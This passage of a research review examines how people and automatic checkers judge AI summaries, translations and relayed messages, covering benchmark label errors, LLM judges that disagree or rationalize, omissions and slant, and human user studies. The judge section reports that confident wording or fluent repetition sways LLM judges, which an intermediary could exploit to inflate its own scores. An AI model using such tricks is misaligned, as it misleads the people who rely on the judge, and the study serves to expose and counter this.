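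The four benchmarks had no labels for single sentences, so the researchers had five open language models judge every sentence. They then compared the human label for each summary with the lowest sentence verdict (the strict rule) and with the average verdict. On two benchmarks, the average correlated better with the human labels for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the five. With the most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, the correlations on the largest benchmark were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict rule, while on another they were 0.41 and 0.40. Even the higher correlations are low, so neither rule predicts the human labels well.

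False alarms could also explain the pattern, because a single one is enough to fail a summary under the strict rule but hardly changes an average. A model that is wrong about one sentence in ten would raise at least one false alarm in 57% of flawless eight-sentence summaries, if its errors were independent. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had 492 sentences checked by hand and found that the models' error rates were too low to account for the pattern.

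Their more direct evidence is easier to interpret. They looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which each of the five models had flagged at least one sentence, not necessarily the same one. These were 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them per benchmark, concentrating on sentences that all five models had flagged, and confirmed 61 of 78 as unfaithful. Some of the errors were trivial, such as website menu text copied into a summary. Others were wrong names, overstatements or statements attributed to the wrong person.

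Benchmark organizers rank checkers by how well their verdicts match such labels, so a checker that passes an otherwise good summary despite one bad sentence can outrank a checker that flags the sentence.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested human annotators' labels by asking people to decide which label was correct when a model and an annotator disagreed. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for hallucinations in two older collections of news summaries, 235 from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. At least one model disagreed with the human label in 41 cases from QAGS-C and 242 from SummEval. Two team members reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases and the first 100 from SummEval.

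When both models found a hallucination that the annotators had not, the reviewers agreed with the models in nine of ten cases from QAGS-C and all 34 from SummEval. SummEval's labels were supposed to be strict, since a summary counted as faithful only if three experts all gave it full marks for consistency. The reviewers agreed with the models less often when both had passed a summary that was labelled hallucinated, in six of 11 cases from QAGS-C and 21 of 29 from SummEval.

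However, the design favoured the models. The reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and a well-argued reason can be persuasive even when it is wrong. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes settled the case: one from each reviewer, one from each model and one for the original label. In these cases, the models' verdict always prevailed if both had agreed against the label.

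The gains in accuracy are also weaker evidence than they seem. With the revised labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86% to 90%. But Atasoy and colleagues revised only disputed cases, most of which had counted against the model, so almost any revision would have helped it. Deciding all 41 cases by coin toss would have raised its accuracy to about 91%. Gemini's rise from 88% to 96% is too large to explain this way. The benchmarks probably do understate the accuracy of good checkers, mainly because the original annotators missed errors. Nobody reviewed the cases in which both models agreed with the label, so any errors that the annotators and both models missed remain in the labels.

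### Judges that disagree, and judges that rationalize

Two AI judges can rate the same summaries very differently. In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate 1,000 Bengali news summaries written by a small model the researchers had trained. GPT-5.2 flagged no hallucinations, while Claude flagged them in 25.5% of the summaries. The average faithfulness score was 9.64 out of 10 from GPT-5.2 and 7.82 from Claude.

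Five members of the team then rated 200 of the summaries without knowing which judge had produced which rating. In the half where the judges agreed, the annotators confirmed both judges 93% of the time. In the other half, they agreed with Claude in 84% of cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%, which add up to more than 100% because they could accept both ratings. Their own findings on hallucination matched Claude's 82% of the time and GPT-5.2's 41%. Since GPT-5.2 never reported a hallucination, the annotators must have found hallucinations in 59% of the summaries compared. Disputed cases make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set, so this figure does not give a rate for all 1,000 summaries. Claude's 25.5% is not a reliable estimate either.

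GPT-5.2 had come within 0.3 points of first place in the FaithLens tests, which were in English and asked about one claim at a time. In Bengali, it had to rate a whole summary for several qualities at once. Either difference could explain its leniency, and a user who saw only the English scores would have no warning of it. A second judge would at least have revealed the problem.

A judge's explanation may not help the user decide whether to trust it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied rationalization, in which a judge justifies its verdict with reasons that did not produce it. A language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and five small open models judged which was better. The researchers then changed only the labels on the summaries, for example by marking one as written by a language model and the other by an older program. Since the texts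 stayed the same, any change in the verdict must have come from the labels or the prompt.

With an ordinary prompt, the judges almost never rated the paraphrases equal. When the labels were first swapped and then corrected, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations, and at most 10% of those from three of the other judges, also followed the labels while the verdict stayed the same.

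The direction of the effect is less clear. When the labels were true, every shift in the verdicts was in the direction expected from the labels, but when they were swapped, hardly any were. A judge that only followed labels should have reversed its preference after the swap. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, and the judges were models of seven to nine billion parameters, much weaker than current ones. The study is better evidence that such judges are unstable than that they favor one kind of author.

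Two manipulations are more relevant because an intermediary could use them to raise its own score. Adding fluent repetition to one summary moved between 4% and 11% of verdicts in its favour, and rewriting it in a more confident tone had an effect of the same size. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them easier to sway, perhaps because they can mistake a confident tone for fluency. A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and then bases its scores only on those notes, which it may not change. With this procedure, neither manipulation moved more than 2% of verdicts, and showing judges the true labels changed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases.

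### Accurate summaries that leave things out

If the AI deletes the invented shelter, its summary becomes "The clinic supports the new bus route." The source implies this sentence, every question based on the sentence has the same answer in both texts, and its only claim is correct. The summary scores perfectly on each of these checks, but the minister still does not know that the clinic may object.

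The cause is the direction of the comparison. These methods start from the summary and look for support in the source, so they measure

faithfulness score = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary.

A claim that never reaches the summary appears in neither number. To detect omissions, a checker has to start from the source:

coverage = important points of the source that the summary includes / all important points of the source.

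The clinic made two points and the summary includes one, so its coverage is 50%.

Checking only for support also favours short summaries. Suppose an AI gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently of the others. A summary with five claims is then free of errors 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. On a leaderboard that counts summaries with errors, the AI could rank higher by saying less. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps readers spot this, but they can't tell from the length which facts are missing.

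Research on how LLM judges work gives some reason to doubt that they detect omissions, although they could in principle do so and many prompts ask for completeness. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, planted eight kinds of error in news summaries and traced how two open LLM judges produced their ratings. In both models, the early layers registered an error at the position of the altered word. Middle layers passed the information to the end of the text, and the rating formed about four-fifths of the way through the network. An omission leaves no altered word at which this process could start. The judges may have another way to detect omissions, but the experiment did not test this because none of the eight error types was an omission.

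Human labels can also miss omissions. Malin and colleagues had people score each point in the AI's summary of a dialogue, then averaged the scores. A point the summary leaves out receives no score, so it cannot lower the average.

Several existing methods measure coverage, at least in part. ROUGE does so crudely, by counting how many of the words in a human-written summary also appear in the automatic one. AskQE and Xu and colleagues' claim-by-claim critic detect omissions but can miss additions, whereas QAGS does the reverse. A thorough check would need to look for both.

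Asking an LLM judge for a separate coverage score is simpler. In the Bengali experiment, coverage scored lowest of the four qualities rated, averaging 6.4 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for faithfulness. The two judges that disagreed badly about hallucinations gave similar coverage scores, 6.5 and 6.3. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but Sumit and colleagues do not separately report how well the coverage scores matched their annotators' scores.

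Even a perfect coverage score would not reveal a slant. For example, the minister's consultation might contain 20 main points, 12 for the bus route and eight against, and two AIs might each write a summary that accurately reports ten of them.

| | Slanted summary | Balanced summary |
|---|---|---|
| Points in favour included | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Points against included | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Faithfulness score | 100% | 100% |
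| Coverage | 50% | 50% |

Only the separate counts for each side reveal the slant in the first summary. To produce them, someone has to list the important points and decide which side each one favours. A language model could make the list, but if it shares the summarizer's slant, it may leave out the same points. If someone showed the clinic the summary, it would immediately notice that its own condition was missing.

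## Experiments with people relying on translations they cannot read

A check on a translation is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision. A doctor may ignore a low quality score, or trust a bad translation because its back-translation looks fine. Several research groups have therefore given checks like these to people who can't read the translations and recorded their decisions.

### Back-translation can reassure or alarm

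In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian. Each form came with a message to convey, such as a special request to a hotel. Participants could reword their English as often as they liked and watch the translation change. On some forms they also saw a back-translation, suggested paraphrases, or red highlighting on words that a quality estimation program linked to likely errors. Participants rated their confidence in each finished translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated its quality.

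Across 2,486 completed forms, back-translation raised confidence by about 0.6 points. Quality rose by less than 0.1, which was not significant. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14), although most of the translations were good and left little room for improvement.

The participants' edits may explain why rewording didn't help more. When back-translation was the only aid, their edits brought the translation 0.33 points closer to their English but moved that English 0.24 points further from the message they were supposed to send. Zouhar and colleagues think the raters may have been too strict about harmless rewording. Some edits worked. "I teach my son English" was first translated into Czech as teaching an Englishman, and adding "language" fixed it. Others backfired. Replacing "has expired" with "out of date" made the Czech describe an identity card as obsolete.

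In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions. The researchers deliberately included many difficult sentences. Bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate, and nine of the 28 posed at least a moderate clinical risk.

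Each participant first judged the translations without help. Then 35 of them judged the same translations again with a back-translation, and the other 30 did so with a quality estimate in words, such as "retains most of the meaning". The main score rewarded confident right answers and penalized confident wrong ones, with 100 meaning always right and fully confident. Quality estimates raised the score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation left it almost unchanged (7.9 before, 8.6 after).

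For dangerous translations, the result was the opposite. When the sentence told a patient how to take two antibiotics, 94% of the physicians with a back-translation withheld the bad Chinese version, compared with 53% of those with a quality estimate. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91% and 37%. Neither aid helped much with a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, for which only 31% and 23% withheld the translation. The quality estimation program had rated two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the source, which led to some of the physicians' mistakes.

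Mehandru and colleagues conclude that back-translation and quality estimates complement each other. That may be right, but they did not test the two together, and the physicians with back-translations were also worse at accepting good translations. Physicians could catch every dangerous error by withholding every translation, but that would help no patient. Back-translation probably made the physicians more cautious as well as better informed, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The physicians also had little confidence in using back-translation at work, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for quality estimates.

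### Four aids for the same decision

Ki, Duh and Carpuat compared more kinds of help in *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025). English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether a Spanish translation of COVID-19 guidance was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the 20 translations safe and ten unsafe. Nearly all the unsafe translations contained a serious error that the researchers had inserted, such as an omission or a changed meaning.

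The 72 people in the analysis decided about each translation alone, then again with one of four aids:

- highlights on the Spanish words that a quality estimation model had marked as errors
- a short explanation of the translation's quality by Llama-3 70B
- a back-translation by Google Translate
- a table of questions produced by AskQE, with the answers from the source beside those from the back-translation

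Each aid went to 18 people, who made 360 decisions between them.

| Aid | Correct alone | Correct with aid | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Would use again (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59% | 65% | 52 | 36 | 3.89 |
| Explanation | 63% | 69% | 69 | 48 | 4.11 |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 68 | 26 | 4.06 |
| Question table | 66% | 77% | 68 | 28 | 4.22 |

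Every aid except highlights improved decisions significantly. Explanations, back-translations and question tables led people to reverse almost the same number of wrong decisions, but explanations also led them to reverse far more right ones. Users can't check the verdict an explanation gives, whereas back-translations and question tables provide English text that they can compare for themselves.

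Highlights came closest to winning trust without improving decisions. People were fairly willing to use them again, even though they marked words the participants couldn't read. One participant complained of being unable to judge "how wrong/right the error detection is". Participants also overrated explanations, scoring them as helpful as back-translations and question tables, at 4.39 out of 5, although explanations improved accuracy only about half as much.

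Participants who used the question table had the best final score, but their lead over those who used back-translation was not significant, and they were already more accurate before they saw the table. The sentences also came from the collection that the same researchers had used to develop AskQE. A plain back-translation, which anyone can get from a free app, may work just as well. No participants took a second look without an aid, so part of every gain may come from the second look itself.

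Unsafe translations remained harder to judge than safe ones. Without help, people judged 73% of the safe translations correctly but only 51% of the unsafe ones. Even with a question table, they approved 31% of the unsafe ones. Half the translations in the experiment were unsafe, a much higher share than most users would face. If one in 20 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, about 3.4% of the translations they approved without help would be unsafe, compared with 1.9% with the table. With the table, they would also send 18% of all translations to a reviewer, and four-fifths of those would be safe.

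### Warnings in a language the user can read

Highlights might help more when they mark words that the user understands. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with English translations of spoken French. For each of 16 passages, 45 participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A language model then answered a question from the resulting text. Participants earned points if the answer was correct and lost points if a bad translation made it wrong. The more sentences they sent, the less they earned.

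With highlights, 70% of answers were correct, compared with 65% when participants had no aid. But participants' average score with highlights was the lowest, at 38.5 points compared with 46.9, because they often paid to retranslate whatever was highlighted. With the translation program's transcript of the spoken French, 68% of answers were correct and the average score was the highest, at 49.8.

The 13 participants with only basic French did not follow this pattern. They scored 41.8 with highlights, 39.6 with no aid and 34.0 with transcripts. Each average comes from four or five people, so this is weak evidence, but it makes sense that a French transcript doesn't help someone who can't read French. Participants with better French improved with practice, while those with basic French tended to send more and more sentences for retranslation. The highlights were probably better than a real product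 could offer, because the program that made them had access to a correct English version.

A second translation can also warn readers where it disagrees with the first. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested this with 26 US intelligence analysts who regularly sort foreign-language material they can't read. The analysts had to pick out relevant comments from Persian news sites. Twelve saw output from one neural translation system, and 14 saw output from two systems trained on different data.

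The second translation multiplied the odds of a correct decision about relevance by 2.26. An analyst who was right 75% of the time with one translation would be right about 87% of the time with two. The analysts also became more confident, and their confidence was still a good guide to their accuracy, whereas the confidence of the people filling in Czech and Estonian forms was not. An older, rule-based system with clumsy output helped analysts spot the names of relevant groups and countries.

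The material favoured the second translation, however, because Martindale and Carpuat aimed to include at least two comments in each task that the first system had translated misleadingly and the second adequately. Even so, the extra translation did not significantly improve judgements of whether a comment was for or against its subject, which analysts with one translation got right about 70% of the time. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to catch a slanted translation by adding a second one, since a slant might change which side a comment appears to take.

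### Fluent errors and clumsy ones

Most people who use machine translation have no help judging its output. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied what such users notice, using 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. For each of four messages, they saw the Spanish and an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two photographs showed the right place. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

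The first and last translations were always correct. The middle two contained one of three kinds of error:

- Clumsy but harmless wording, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a string instrument.
- A fluent change of meaning that still pointed to the right photograph.
- A fluent change of meaning that pointed to the wrong one. In one message the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

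The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed all three kinds of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the clumsy wording but neither kind of fluent error. The 63 with no Spanish did not rate translations with any kind of error reliably lower than correct ones, even though other English speakers had judged the clumsy sentences disfluent from the English alone. With only about 20 of these visitors for each kind of error, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. These visitors may also have assumed that odd English reflected odd Spanish.

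Misleading translations led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong photograph more often, but the kind of error had no significant effect on confidence at any level of Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language rely on translations mainly because they cannot evaluate them, and less because they believe them. Visitors who had been misled were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but comparing them didn't help those who couldn't read the Spanish.

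Afterwards, the visitors rated how willing they would be to use the translator again. The average was 3.00 out of 5 after harmless fluent errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after clumsy ones. The differences are small, but clumsy wording lowered the ratings at least as much as errors that sent people to the wrong place. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) cites earlier research that similarly found that fluency errors lowered trust more than adequacy errors did. In the museum, misleading errors lowered the ratings only because visitors learned the right answer, which other users may never do.

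Users of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu invented their own tests of its built-in translator, giving it artificial codes and symbols whose meaning they already knew. Success with a code reveals little about how well the translator handles a language such as Spanish. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) points out that users could check the results of these tests but may simply accept translations from languages they don't know.

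### The evaluability gap

In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied people who could read both texts. They gave 306 English speakers what looked like a prototype translator that turned an English text into Chinese and back into English. Participants saw the original and the final English together and rated the translation's overall quality, compared with the original, from 1 to 7.

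The researchers had in fact prepared the outputs in advance. The easy version was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase written mainly for readability. The faithful version was the same paraphrase after a researcher had restored content that it had simplified or dropped. Each participant saw one kind of output, for either two simple stories or two passages from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. The overlap in the table is the share of content words in the source and output combined that appear in both.

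| Source and version | Overlap with source | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, easy | 38% | 5.27 |
| Stories, faithful | 71% | 5.85 |
| *Meditations*, easy | 14% | 5.21 |
| *Meditations*, faithful | 45% | 5.23 |

The faithful version of the stories scored 0.58 points higher. For the *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02, although the easy version had lost much of the original wording. Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that readers can see the source but their overall judgement does not reflect how much of it the output has kept.

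A reader who judges a translation against its source has to understand the source, match each part of it to the output, and decide which differences matter. Displaying the two texts side by side does none of this for her. In a story with 15-word sentences, she can easily spot a missing detail. The sentences from the *Meditations* averaged 72 words, and a reader who hasn't worked out what such a sentence means can't tell what its paraphrase has lost. A minister who finds the right passage in a 300-page consultation may have the same trouble if the passage is a dense legal argument.

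However, the experiment asked participants to rate overall quality, not to find what was missing. Some may have noticed every cut and still thought the readable version of Marcus Aurelius was the better translation, and a single rating can't distinguish them from people who noticed nothing.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The stories and the *Meditations* differ in genre, age and length as well as difficulty, and there were only two texts of each kind. The researchers collected ratings of the easy and faithful versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, while the public was getting used to AI. For the *Meditations*, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.38 to 0.41, so readers may still have modestly preferred either version.

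If the gap is real, then during training even raters who can read both texts may reward a model for dropping difficult content. Mao and colleagues suggest asking about readability and fidelity separately. An automatic check could help, since the quality metric COMET did score the faithful version of the *Meditations* higher, 0.75 to 0.67.

### Conversations in which someone can ask again

Almost none of these experiments involved a two-way conversation. The physicians couldn't ask a patient what she had understood, and the woman in the museum task couldn't rephrase her message. In a live conversation, either person can ask again or notice that an answer doesn't fit the question, which might expose many errors that someone reading alone would miss.

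Recordings of real meetings suggest that asking questions exposes only some misunderstandings. For *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025), two annotators looked for misunderstandings in 14 two-person meetings held across languages. They marked 222 and attributed 36.5% to translation errors and the rest to delays, technical faults and ordinary misunderstandings. The participants acknowledged only 57% of the total. The total combines both annotators' marks, so it may count some misunderstandings twice. It also doesn't show how many more there would have been if the participants had been unable to ask questions.

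The stakes were mostly low as well. Participants who made a wrong decision lost some points or a small bonus, and the physicians knew that no patient would receive the translations. The researchers also told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore legal liability. Physicians might be more careful with a real patient, or they might have less time to compare a back-translation with the original.

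Researchers have studied the recipient of the translation less. Ki and colleagues tested only the English speaker who shares the guidance, and they note that back-translation would not suit the Spanish-speaking neighbour, who would need other kinds of help. None of the translators in these experiments had an interest in the outcome.

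## Experiments on what summaries and relayed messages lose

Readers of a summary seldom open the source, so it matters whether the source would have led them to a different decision. Several research groups have tested this by giving some people the source and others an AI's version of it.

### Whether a summary supports the same decision

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on financial documents, with language models in place of human investors. They collected 300 extracts from quarterly filings, in which managers discuss their company's results, and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from large US companies in 2025. GPT-5.4 mini condensed each document into a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read either the original or the bullet points and gave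 a bearish, neutral or bullish verdict.

A model sometimes changes its verdict when it reads the same document again, so the researchers measured that too.

| What the deciding model read | Changed verdicts, filings | Changed verdicts, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
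| The better of two such summaries, chosen by checking both against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Reading an ordinary summary instead of the original changed the verdict on nearly a third of the filings, more than four times as often as rereading the original did. Longer summaries changed fewer verdicts, but even those with 40 bullet points changed more than rereading did.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues split the documents into single facts and separated headline results from context, such as caveats, comparisons and bad news that offsets good news. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. The researchers then took summaries that had changed a verdict and put some of the missing facts back. For filings, restoring context brought back the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts.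 For calls, the difference was smaller (33% against 19% to 27%). Missing context therefore explains some of the changed verdicts, but in most cases restoring it did not bring back the original verdict.

In a call with Lockheed Martin, for example, managers described their opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield, as fluid and not yet quantifiable. A summary that mentions the opportunity without that warning is accurate but sounds much more promising. Reporting the clinic's support for the bus route without its condition has the same defect. Checks that only test whether the source backs a claim would pass both.

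A human analyst might react differently from these models, perhaps by becoming suspicious of a summary with no caveats. The verdict on the full document may also be wrong. Lee and colleagues compared the methods with real outcomes only once, in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. The correlation between its forecasts and actual returns was about an eighth weaker with ordinary summaries than with the full documents, and 8.3% stronger with the checked summaries. They give no margin of error for these figures, but the second result suggests that a good summary can also remove distractions.

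On filings, telling the model to keep caveats and comparisons reduced changed verdicts by about a third. Adding a check against the source was not significantly better.

Scientific summaries lose context too. Lee and colleagues cite *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that language models often overgeneralize a study's conclusions and omit details that limit its scope. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in men under 60. The summary "The drug lowers blood pressure" would overstate the result. An automatic check is more likely to catch this than the clinic's missing condition, because the source does not support the broader sentence.

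### Changes of tone

A summary can also keep the facts but change how favourable they sound. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarize product reviews and news interviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in 26% of cases. Newer models were no better than older ones. On interviews, the label changed in 22% to 26% of cases for four older models, while Alessa and colleagues later reported 42% for Gemma 3 27B and 46% for Qwen3 4B.

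A summary can get a different label from its source and still be accurate. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, includes a long review of a Samsung tablet. The customer likes the apps and the price, complains about the storage, speakers and battery, and returns the tablet. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the apps, several of the complaints and the return. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary seems fair, since the customer returned the tablet.

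Alessa and colleagues also found that about 10% of summaries drew noticeably more on the beginning of a text than on its middle. They assumed that every part of an interview matters equally. The area chair who assessed the paper for a conference disagreed, pointing out that if this were true, the researchers would have had no reason to summarize the interviews.

In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. However, the researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed a review's tone, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier tests of four models, only 1.4% to 2.2% of product reviews changed from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would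 presumably discourage buyers. The purchase experiment is good evidence that a reversed tone changes decisions, but it doesn't measure the effect of an average summary.

The researchers tried 18 ways of reducing these changes and found none that worked for every model and problem. Instructing a model not to make the changes had very little effect. When a prompt told Llama 3 8B not to alter the sentiment, its rate of changed labels went from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews.

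Readers who also see the source are better protected, but the order in which they read the two matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying a friend four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers made versions of real Amazon summaries with the opposite slant, for example by describing a camera's autofocus as slow instead of fast.

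Summaries moved opinions in the direction of their slant, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. A summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. A minister who starts with a slanted summary can therefore still recover by reading the source, though reading 300 pages takes much longer than reading a few product reviews.

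Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Surveys that ask people how much they rely on AI summaries may therefore underestimate that reliance.

### A hundred retellings

Several AI systems may condense, rewrite or adapt a document, such as a news report, before a person reads it. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) studied long chains of this kind using a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy of the model received the previous copy's text and an instruction to pass on "the important parts". After 100 retellings, a final copy rewrote the text for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 chains for each test.

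The researchers began with an invented news article about a city called Riverside, which planned to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The article had 195 words, and the researchers tracked 26 of its facts. After 100 retellings, about 50 words and nine of those facts remained. Most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings, after which the text changed little.

The name of the city always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did. Only about a third of the dates and vote counts remained. Percentages, quotations, claims and hedges survived least often, and a single retelling removed half of the claims and hedges. In this article, the case against the project relied mainly on these kinds of details. A councillor called the timeline unrealistic, warned that the budget was likely to grow, and cited an earlier project that had gone 40% over budget. A model that keeps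 hard facts more reliably than claims can therefore weaken one side of an argument without being biased toward either side.

Readers of the original article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. Among those who read the retold version, 88% knew how many residents supported the renovation, but only 1% could name the councillor who had voted against it. They did notice that the text lacked information, rating it 2.86 out of 7 for informativeness, compared with 3.49 for the original. Support for the renovation did not differ significantly between the groups.

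Retelling also removed differences in confidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners, with wording that ranged from "speculative" evidence to "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so someone at the end of the chain could hardly tell whether the source had been guessing or certain. Yet readers found the retold texts more credible than the originals, by 0.6 points out of 7 for a hedged text and 0.9 for an assertive one. The researchers had deliberately given the originals too much or too little confidence, so retelling might not make ordinary prose more credible.

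Another set of texts announced a change of job in an angry, anxious, disgusted, hopeful or joyful tone. After ten retellings, an LLM judge recognized disgust in 16% of the disgusted posts, and most of them had become hopeful or anxious. After 100 retellings, the judge still classed 96% of the anxious posts as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry. When the last copy of the model rewrote them for a human reader, those figures fell to 27% and 59%, and most of the posts that lost their original emotion became hopeful. This final rewrite is more relevant to everyday use than the retellings because it took only one step. An intermediary that makes a frightened patient sound hopeful could mislead a doctor even if it reports every symptom.

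A chain of 100 is far longer than most real ones, and Ghafouri and Ferrara tested only one model. Their instruction also invited each copy to leave things out.

### Relays that have to pass everything on

A capable model loses almost nothing when it is told to pass on the whole message. For *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote work handovers that each contained 12 facts, such as who was responsible for a task, its deadline and its budget. Six copies of a model, instructed in this way, relayed each handover in turn. Zeng compared a strong model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, with a very small one, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and tested each with five formats, from free prose to labelled fields. The strong model then graded the messages by answering 12 questions from each message alone.

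The strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts after six steps, whatever the format. In most formats, it lost the missing facts when it first converted the original text, and later copies preserved the rest. If it had lost 2.7% at every step, only about 85% would have remained. When each step also required identifying the most urgent part of the handover, the messages became longer but not noticeably less accurate.

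After six steps, the small model preserved only 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format. When told to write prose and keep every name and number exactly, it preserved 96% after one step and 82% after six. When it had to fill in a fixed set of labelled fields, it made more mistakes at first but then lost little, going from 80% after one step to 75% after six. The fields might have done better in a very long chain. For the strong model, the instruction to be exact worked as well as any structured format, with a perfect score after six steps.

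Zeng's relays and those of Ghafouri and Ferrara differ in length, text and model, but the instruction probably explains much of the difference in results. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such collapses happen where each stage has to transform the content instead of copying it. A summarizer always has to transform its source, so Zeng's reassuring result applies better to messages than to summaries.

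Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In 164 chains of the small model, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with a false one after the third step. Three steps later, the false name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. True names survived about as often in otherwise identical chains. The false name did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts.

No copy could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the message contradicted the false name. Zeng also didn't run this test with the strong model. A model that keeps 97% of all facts would very likely keep a false one too, but it might detect an error that conflicts with the rest of the message, such as a deadline that falls before the start date. A claim that passes through six AIs unchanged is no better supported than it was at the start.

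### One statement for many people

A summary of a consultation with hundreds of sources can represent most of them well while leaving a few out entirely. Suppose the responses make ten different points and the summary has room for three. If the AI picks points at random, each has a 30% chance of being included. If it picks the three most common, a point made by one respondent in 20 will probably never appear, however many times the AI summarizes the responses. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which summaries of opinions strengthened the majority's leaning and weakened the minority's.

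Ghafouri and Ferrara tested which arguments remain when a text containing several is retold many times. They wrote texts on two disputes, one about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses and one about a controversial speaker at a university. Each text contained one persuasive and one weaker argument on each side. After 100 retellings, 25% of the content of the persuasive arguments remained, compared with 14% for the weaker ones. The share that remained was almost the same for both sides, at 19% for the arguments in favour and 20% for those against.

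Much of the loss came from competition between arguments. When the environmental argument for apartments went through the chain alone, 34% of its content survived, compared with 14% when it went through alongside other arguments. A weaker argument here means one that people find less persuasive, and it may still be correct or matter a great deal to those who make it.

A third text described three views of how organizations should handle personal data. After retelling, the texts contained on average fewer than one of the three. The researchers counted a view as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some paraphrases. Views that the original had attributed to different observers also became considerations in a numbered framework. A minister who reads about "three key considerations" may not realize that the bus company holds one of them and the clinic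 another.

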